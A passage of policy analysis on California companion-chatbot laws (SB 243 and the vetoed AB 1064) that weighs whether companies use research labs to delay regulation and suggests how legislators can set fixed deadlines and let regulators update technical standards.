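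The evidence that chatbot companies have used labs this way is much weaker. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots met basic safety requirements. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign, though Common Sense Media had sponsored the bill and was not a neutral source. Character.AI announced its lab 16 days after the veto, so the lab cannot have influenced that decision.

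Legislators can guard against delay by setting a fixed date for a duty to begin, whether or not a lab has finished its research. If a company asks them to wait, they can ask when the lab will publish and what the company will do if the findings are bad. They can also let the regulator update technical details, such as the acceptable rate of missed crises, as better evidence arrives.
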